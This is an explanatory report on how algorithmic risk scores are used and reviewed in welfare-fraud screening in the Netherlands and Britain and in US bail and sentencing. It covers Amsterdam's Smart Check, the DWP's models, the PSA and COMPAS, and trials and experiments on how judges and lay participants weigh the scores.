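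SGH completes about 300 cases a month. It would need to complete at least 675 for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

The authorities also took children from some of the affected families into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government had promised to reassess all of those files but is not doing so for now. The children may have more success in court. In a judgment published in November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to the MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

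### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. City officials knew about the childcare scandal. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, another welfare-fraud system.

Caseworkers in the city read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model could take over the first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and a larger share of investigations would be justified.

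The city took unusual care with the model, which used 15 facts about an applicant, such as her assets and whether she had received benefits before. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the city tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The designers also chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow. The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

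Amsterdam planned more human review than most agencies do. According to the city's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation. A second would investigate, and someone from another department would make the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

A committee of welfare recipients and their advocates still wanted the city to stop. In March 2022 they wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs from the model, but it went ahead.

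#### Four ways to count wrong flags

The city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
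| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, who were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. But by the measure in the last row, it was biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken.

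Both results are possible because staff judged that more of the non-Dutch applications in these data deserved investigation. That judgement may be biased, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

To correct the model, the city refitted it after changing how much each past case counted. Cases in which investigators had found a real problem now counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. The city did the opposite for cases in which investigators had found nothing. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap in the last row of the table widened, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

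The city also tested its caseworkers for the same bias, which agencies rarely do. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It had hoped for fewer investigations but got more, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications with real problems. Bias also returned in a different form, as the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

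The extra investigations are fairly easy to explain. The city had fitted the model to 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were justified. Among ordinary applicants, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. A model fitted to a group with so many justified investigations will tend to overestimate the risk in everyone else, and a higher threshold would have corrected that. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, because dividing 1,600 applications into several groups leaves few wrong flags to compare.

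The pilot provides limited evidence about the human check. Staff must have rejected some flags, since that is how the city knew those flags were wrong. But if staff upheld a wrong flag, the city's figures would count it as a success for the model. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

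#### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm contained "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

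Amsterdam then returned screening to caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, they were biased against women and Dutch applicants, the same groups that the model had wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, regrets that the city did not confront their bias. The city promised a report on it but has postponed it several times.

This seems a fair criticism of what the city did next, but not of its decision to stop. The city had no good reason to keep a model that found no more problems than caseworkers and caused more investigations, even if it was no more biased than they were. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks it should never have tried to predict people's behaviour this way. He suggested that Amsterdam could build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.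 If that algorithm flagged someone wrongly, they would get an unnecessary letter.

### Britain's hidden score

DWP staff review requests for Universal Credit advances without seeing the score, so, unlike the Dutch officials, they have no high score to defer to. But hiding the score doesn't help them notice if the model picks too many people of one nationality.

DWP at first told Parliament that its checks for bias had found no areas of concern, according to Parallel Parliament. But Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the charity told MPs the system for advances had discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning.

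DWP has since published a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025. It still defends the model on the grounds that flagged requests are three times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a control group, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. Even so, most flags could be wrong. If 2% of the control group were fraudulent, about 6% of the flagged requests would be, and the other 94% would come from honest people. Fraud may well be more common than that among requests for advances, and then more of the flags would be right.

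DWP's top civil servant told MPs that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model, directly saving less than £5 million over three years. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* contrasts this with the much larger savings that DWP attributes to its other controls.

Calculating how often staff overruled the model would also require the number of flagged requests they approved. Staff refused 7,000 people, so they cleared half of the flagged requests if the model flagged 14,000, and 93% if it flagged 100,000. Some of the people they refused may still have been honest.

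In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed between groups. Lilian Greenwood answered for DWP that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That may be accurate, since a flagged advance goes to an employee for review, but she gave none of the figures he asked for.

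DWP used to pause some Universal Credit claims while officials checked what its software had flagged. A senior official later told MPs that the department had stopped doing this after complaints from claimants and politicians, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. This removed one source of harm, because honest claimants who are flagged can now pay their rent while they wait.

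#### The new test on case reviews

DWP is testing a model that chooses which existing Universal Credit claims to review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers have warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants.

These checks are called Targeted Case Reviews. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review can find that DWP is paying someone too much or too little, or that there may be fraud. So a flag is not necessarily an accusation, and a few claimants may end up better off. For the rest, a review is still stressful, and honest claimants have to prove again that they qualify.

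When DWP told MPs about its plan to use details of past cases to find fraud in these reviews, it admitted that the system, which was still at an early stage, contained bias, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*.

A DWP official has also argued that publishing too much about its models could help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs*. That is a good reason to withhold which facts raise a claimant's score, but not how often staff clear the people the models flag, because a fraudster could do little with that number.

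### What reviewers can and cannot correct

The Dutch officials mostly left the score uncorrected. They could not see why a case had been flagged, and they worked under rules that could leave someone thousands of euros in debt over an unsigned form. Amsterdam's staff did clear wrong flags, but they were also biased when they chose cases themselves. DWP's reviewers may be correcting most of the model's mistakes or very few. It would be reckless to adopt a score on the assumption that staff will correct its mistakes.

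Even perfect reviewers could not fix a score that flags honest people in one group more often than in another, because they see only the people it flags. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, and 200 in each group are committing fraud. The score flags 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, and within each group it does no better than chance. The reviewers find every fraud among the flagged cases, 40 in the first group and 20 in the second, and accuse nobody wrongly. But they have investigated 1,960 honest people in the first group and only 980 in the second.

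The agency's records now show twice as much fraud in the first group, although the true rates are the same. If the agency trains its next model on those records and counts everyone it didn't investigate as honest, the new model will probably flag the first group more often too. The records are biased even though each reviewer did her job properly.

An agency can detect this by having staff review a random sample of claims mixed in with the flagged ones, without telling them which are which. In this example, the random sample would show that both groups commit fraud equally often. DWP already mixes a control group into its reviews of advances. It could also have a second team recheck some of the flags that the first team upheld, which would show how many of those claimants were honest.

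## Do risk scores improve bail and sentencing decisions?

Courts offer better evidence than benefit agencies about what happens when an official sees a risk score. A court records whether each defendant came back for the next hearing, so researchers can compare the prediction with the result. One American county has also tested a bail score in a randomised trial.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and separates three questions: whether a score predicts what defendants will do, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with it. A score that predicts better than judges might still not improve their decisions, because they may ignore it or overrule it in the wrong cases.

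### How a defendant gets a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how a defendant will behave if released before trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine facts it uses, which cover the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It does not use race or sex. The PSA assigns each fact a fixed number of points and converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

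Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He is already awaiting trial on another charge, has one previous conviction for a misdemeanour (a less serious offence) and missed a hearing last year. Imai (2025), in the slides for *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, sets out the scoring rule, which gives him these points:

| | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
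| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Previous misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

If the defendant were 23, his risk score for a new arrest would be 4 instead of 5. The nine facts don't include why he missed the hearing. A local policy then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail, which the judge can reject.

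COMPAS, the commercial score that Wisconsin judges consult at sentencing, is harder to explain because its developer, Northpointe (now called Equivant), does not publish the weights. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire and their record. Attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is also roughly a weighted sum. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) matched its accuracy with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

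Most of the tools in use are simple statistical models like these. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one court or parole system that used more advanced machine learning, Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations have given mixed results on whether advanced methods predict crime better. These methods help most with complicated data such as images and text, whereas a bail score usually uses only a few facts.

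### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually measure these tools by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For example, suppose two rearrested people scored 5 and 3, and three people who weren't rearrested scored 2, 3 and 4. Pairing each rearrested person with each of the others gives six pairs. The person who scored 5 ranks above all three others. The rearrested person who scored 3 ranks above one, ties with one and ranks below one. Counting the tie as half, the total is 4.5 out of 6, so the AUC is 0.75.

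Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUC ranges from two systematic reviews. The range was 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools used before trial, including the PSA and COMPAS, and 0.42 to 0.82 for nine tools used at sentencing. An AUC of 0.42 is worse than guessing. In studies of more than 500 people, the range narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75, so small samples probably explain some of the extremes. If we pair a person who had the predicted outcome with one who didn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks the two in the wrong order about three times in ten.

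The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. A tool could rank everyone correctly and still estimate a defendant's risk at 60% when the true figure is 10%. Very few studies report *calibration*, which is how closely the estimated risks match the actual rates.

Supporters often describe a tool as "validated", but a tool can earn that label even if people with higher scores do only slightly worse than people with lower scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research Summary* (2021) cites studies from New Jersey, New Mexico, North Carolina and Texas as showing that the PSA is a valid predictor, meaning that people with higher scores did worse.

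Because arrests partly reflect policing, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed hearings, which courts record whatever the police do.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years, judging by new arrests. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag. Their data give these results:

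| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 44.9% | 23.5% |

ProPublica emphasised the last row. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged.

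Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that a score meant much the same for both racial groups. The third row supports them, since about six in ten flagged defendants in each group were arrested again.

Both sides were right about the numbers, which are connected by the earlier formula for wrong flags, r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p. Here b is the base rate, r is the share of reoffenders flagged and p is the share of flags that are right. Chouldechova (2017) sets out the formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Among N people, the score correctly flags N × b × r, and there are (1 − p) / p wrong flags for every right one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the N × (1 − b) people who don't reoffend gives the formula.

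The formula gives about 45% for Black defendants (0.720 × 0.514 / 0.486 × 0.370 / 0.630) and about 24% for white defendants (0.523 × 0.394 / 0.606 × 0.409 / 0.591).

If Northpointe's score had caught 65% of reoffenders in each group, and 62% of its flags had been correct in each group, it would still have wrongly flagged about 42% of Black non-reoffenders and 26% of white ones. The different base rates therefore account for most of the gap that ProPublica found. Unless a score makes no mistakes, it can't have equal values on all three measures for both groups while their base rates differ.

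A court could use a higher threshold for Black defendants so that fewer of them are wrongly flagged. A flag would then mean a higher risk for a Black defendant than for a white one, and a judge would treat two people with the same score differently because of race. A more accurate formula would shrink the problem, but deciding which inequality is worse would still require a moral judgment.

Northpointe's defence also relies on arrests measuring crime fairly. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the true base rates are closer together than 51% and 39%.

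### What *Loomis* permits

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS the same year in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges that arose from a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was secret. The court answered that he could check the facts behind it, since they came from public records and his own answers. This only partly answers his objection, because a defendant who confirms every fact still can't tell whether the formula gives one of them too much weight. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, which the court allowed for the sake of accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite some supporting research, which shows that a tool that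 treats women like men can overestimate women's risk.

Under the ruling, a judge may use the score to help decide whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison, whether someone can safely live under supervision, and what conditions to set. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because deciding that someone cannot safely live under supervision often amounts to deciding to imprison them.

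The report that contains the score must also warn the judge that:

- the developer keeps secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores describe groups of offenders and cannot single out a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as riskier than they should;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population;
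- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings are fair, but judges have no way to act on them. A judge who reads that the score may overstate minority offenders' risk of reoffending doesn't learn by how much, or whether it has done so for the person in court. Telling judges how often people with each score had reoffended in Wisconsin would probably have been more useful.

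### Comparing scores with judges

In Dressel and Farid's study, members of the public who read short descriptions of defendants predicted reoffending about as well as the COMPAS risk score. But the researchers told them after each answer whether they were right, and judges seldom get feedback that quickly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. Dressel and Farid's participants also read only a few relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find the relevant facts in police reports and lawyers' arguments.

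Studying real judges is harder because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers can't safely assume he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for something that isn't in the data, such as a threat to a witness. This is called the *selective labels problem*. It also affected the PSA's developers, who started with about 1.5 million cases but could use only the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*.

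Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial solution for bail in New York City, which they describe in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Courts there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss a hearing.
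2. A strict judge with a similar caseload releases 80 of 100, and 15 of them miss a hearing.
3. An algorithm ranks the 90 people the lenient judge released, and the researchers imagine jailing the ten it rates riskiest.
4. If six of those ten missed a hearing, only 12 of the remaining 80 did.

The algorithm would have released as many people as the strict judge, with 12 missed hearings instead of 15. Every outcome is known because the lenient judge released all 90 defendants. Outcomes are not known for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

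"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that its algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" mainly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could do either while reducing racial disparities.

The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it applied their usual approach more consistently.

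This is good evidence that a well-built algorithm can predict better than many judges. But the gains come from a simulation, and the algorithm was more sophisticated than the PSA. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's in the cases where they made those mistakes gave better results. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of releasing them.

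### The randomised trial of the PSA

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether the PSA improved decisions in a real court. When someone is in custody after an arrest, a court commissioner chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the person go without paying anything. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff gave the commissioner and the lawyers a printout of the PSA only if the case number was even.

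*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes hearings that lasted three to seven minutes. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of them, so the trial is strong evidence about how the PSA affected him but weaker evidence about judges in general.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) changed the commissioner's decisions. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when he had the PSA and 58% when he didn't. Most of the others affected got cash bail of $500 or less.

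But the results for defendants were almost the same. With the PSA, 28% were accused of a new crime, compared with 27% without it. There was also no significant difference in missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect", which is slightly too strong. An earlier analysis covered 1,891 cases, around 40% of the total, so the full trial had roughly 4,700. A trial of that size would probably detect a four-percentage-point difference in new crimes, but could easily miss a difference of one or two points.

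#### Were the decisions more accurate?

Although crime rates were similar, the commissioner might have made better decisions by imposing less unnecessary bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) examined this. They could not see how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, but because the trial split cases randomly, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the commissioner gives signature bonds to more of these people when he has the PSA, he must be imposing unnecessary bail on fewer.

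In an early table, Imai, Jiang and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble without the PSA risk scores, compared with 53.1% with them, a reduction in unnecessary bail of 0.7 percentage points. The share who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, that is about 1.7 percentage points fewer mistakes, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant improvement either.

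They also estimated that following the PSA's recommendation every time would have led to more unnecessary bail orders than the commissioner made, as would following Llama 3, a language model they gave the same facts. When the outcome was new crime, the commissioner's own decisions were clearly better if one unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which decisions were better.

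This result and the New York study's can both be right because the two studies compared different tools with different judges. A sophisticated algorithm fitted to New York's own cases may well do better than the average New York judge, while a nine-item checklist designed for the whole country does worse than one experienced commissioner in Wisconsin.

#### Why so little changed

Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed hearings only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes or missed hearings through bail decisions.

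The trial may also have understated the effect. Hanson told the researchers that he got better at guessing the PSA's results in cases where he didn't have them. If he used those guesses, the two halves of the trial were more alike than intended.

Hanson thought the PSA had improved his decisions and called it "the best tool I have". He told the researchers he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have had no effect. An agency that had only asked its staff whether the tool helped would have reached the wrong conclusion.

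Comparing the county before and after it adopted the PSA could also have been misleading. The county introduced the PSA in April 2017, the same month that released defendants could start signing up for text-message reminders of their hearings. Without a control group, researchers might have attributed the effects of the reminders to the PSA.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), without an increase in missed hearings or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. But the county made other policy changes at the same time, so the results don't show how much the PSA contributed.

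### Virginia and Kentucky

In the early 2000s, Virginia gave judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent crimes, mainly so that fewer low-risk offenders would go to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people with low scores got shorter sentences and people with high scores got longer ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

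One reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so they received high risk scores, but judges often gave them lighter sentences. The judges may have understood the risk and still chosen leniency, because courts have long seen young people as less to blame. A score that only predicts reoffending does not account for blame.

Other departures from the score are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges in Virginia departed from it by giving Black defendants longer sentences. In a simulation where judges always followed the score's recommendations, imprisonment fell and reoffending rose slightly. That might count as a success in Virginia, since the legislature's main aim was to imprison fewer low-risk people.

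A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and to release people at low or moderate risk without requiring money unless the judge gave a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million cases and found that judges changed how they set bail considerably at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly. Missed hearings and crime before trial also rose. Over time, judges moved back towards their old habits.

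In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to reject a recommendation of release for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

### When judges overrule the score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the evidence from courts and conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. One analysis they cite combined 22 studies and found more encouraging results, which imply that a court locking up 50% of defendants would lock up about 39% if it used a score. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and some probably have the same weakness as a before-and-after comparison in Dane County.

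They also found little sign of automation bias among judges, who often overrule the scores and in Virginia relied on them less over time. But judges are used to deciding for themselves, and lawyers can argue to them that a score is wrong. A caseworker with a long queue and nobody to contest the score may defer to it more.

Frequently overruling a risk algorithm is not a sign of good judgement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their decisions to overrule it were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

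The judges who did better seemed to make good use of facts that the algorithm lacked. For example, they were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of how a defendant will behave. A court could therefore regularly give each judge figures on how the people released against the score's recommendation later behaved. Those figures would still leave out the defendants jailed against its recommendation.

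Dane County has kept the PSA despite disappointing trial results. In January 2020, four years before the final results, the county began printing scores for all eligible defendants in custody instead of half of them, according to Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019). Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports that the trial found no improvement and no harm, and still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use.

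Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research now recommends that courts use the PSA with a locally written table that matches scores to conditions of release. This could work better than using the PSA to set bail if the conditions help people return to court. For example, a court could use the score that predicts missed hearings to decide who gets a reminder call the day before. A mistaken prediction would then do the defendant very little harm. The Dane County trial did not test this use.

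## What experiments show about people checking algorithms

The Dane County trial showed that a bail score changed one commissioner's decisions without improving the results, but it could not show how he weighed the score against what he heard in court. Laboratory experiments can examine more closely how people weigh an algorithm's advice. Researchers pick cases with known outcomes, show the advice to only some participants, and compare everyone's answers with what happened.

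Many of these experiments used members of the public, who were poor at telling good advice from bad. A randomised trial with professional social workers had a more encouraging result.

### Amateurs with a bail score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people in the United States to predict whether defendants would be arrested or miss a hearing if released before trial. (Green later argued that human sign-off is a weak safeguard.) Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, all of whom courts had released, and estimated the probability for each in steps of 10%. Just over half the participants also saw a prediction from a risk score, which the researchers had built to resemble those that courts use. Participants earned more for accurate answers.

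Accuracy was 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which was 1 if the defendant got into trouble and 0 if not. Someone who answered 30% scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the defendant stayed out of trouble and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if not.

| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Share of trouble-free defendants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

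The score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. They might have done as well by ignoring the information they were given and answering 30% every time. About 30% of the defendants in the wider dataset got into trouble, and if the same was true of those in the experiment, that answer would have averaged about 0.79.

Reviewers are supposed to know when to trust the software, but these participants did not. Their ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions did worse. Twenty-five cases may be too few to judge a score's accuracy, but many officials have no better opportunity because they don't find out how their cases turned out.

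Participants also responded differently to Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than people would have guessed without it, it had about 26% more influence on predictions about Black defendants. The difference was small in absolute terms, with the score raising the average prediction by 7.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.4 for white ones. Participants also went above the score's prediction 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% for white ones. This gap seems to be partly due to previous convictions, which Black defendants had more of on average. The score already accounted for those convictions, so participants were counting them twice.

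In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a score and added a second task, predicting whether people would repay loans. Almost every version made participants' predictions more accurate, but none led them to rely more on the score when it was more likely to be right, and none removed racial bias.

#### Harsher decisions from better predictions

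Two people can agree that a defendant has a 40% chance of missing her hearing and still disagree about whether to jail her. A risk score should affect only their estimate of the risk, since how much risk to tolerate is a policy question. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen tested whether scores also affect how much risk people tolerate. The 2,140 participants made decisions about bail or about government loans for home improvements. Green and Chen compared how often participants with and without the score refused bail or a loan to someone they thought equally risky.

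The score made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed how much risk they would accept. In the loans task, participants with the score became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the bail task, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, and the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9%. A county that buys a score to inform its judges could therefore end up with a stricter bail policy without anyone having voted for it.

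Green and Chen accept that judges might not react as amateurs do, but point to evidence that judges have many of the same biases. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a rich one. The experiment cannot show whether the score had changed the judges' estimates of the risk or their tolerance of it.

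### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias by giving participants in the Netherlands a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm didn't follow it more often, which suggests that people don't defer to machines in particular.

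A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this *selective adherence*, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype.

Selective adherence could lead to unfair decisions even when the score itself is fair. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and reviewers clear 60 in the first group but only 40 in the second. That leaves 40 people wrongly accused in the first group and 60 in the second.

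The evidence about officials is weaker. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement might fade as people forget the scandal.

#### Warning people about a model's bias

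An agency could try to keep its staff alert by telling them how biased the software is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 people who had no relevant expertise. Each made parole decisions under three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was between ethnic groups.

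The researchers took criminal histories from the COMPAS data and made copies that differed in race and sex. The same record might belong to a white woman in one profile and a Black man in another, so differences in how participants treated the groups could not come from the records.

With the charts, participants showed less ethnic and gender bias than when they decided alone, but they were only marginally fairer than with AI recommendations that came without a chart. The recommendations were designed to be balanced, so much of the benefit may have come from even-handed advice. The charts were also simulated, with randomly generated levels of bias. The experiment suggests that a warning can make people more careful about fairness, but it didn't test whether they can correct a model that is actually biased.

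### A trial with social workers

Experts may have better reasons than amateurs for disagreeing with software, but research has not settled whether they resist automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. Some found automation bias and others found little or none, and results were also mixed in the studies of experts. Ziadeh and Knoche also say that too few studies tested the people who would use the tool.

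Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested how social workers in a large Colorado county use an algorithm's risk scores. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator. They send one in about 30% of cases. In the trial, the teams saw a risk score for some families and not for others.

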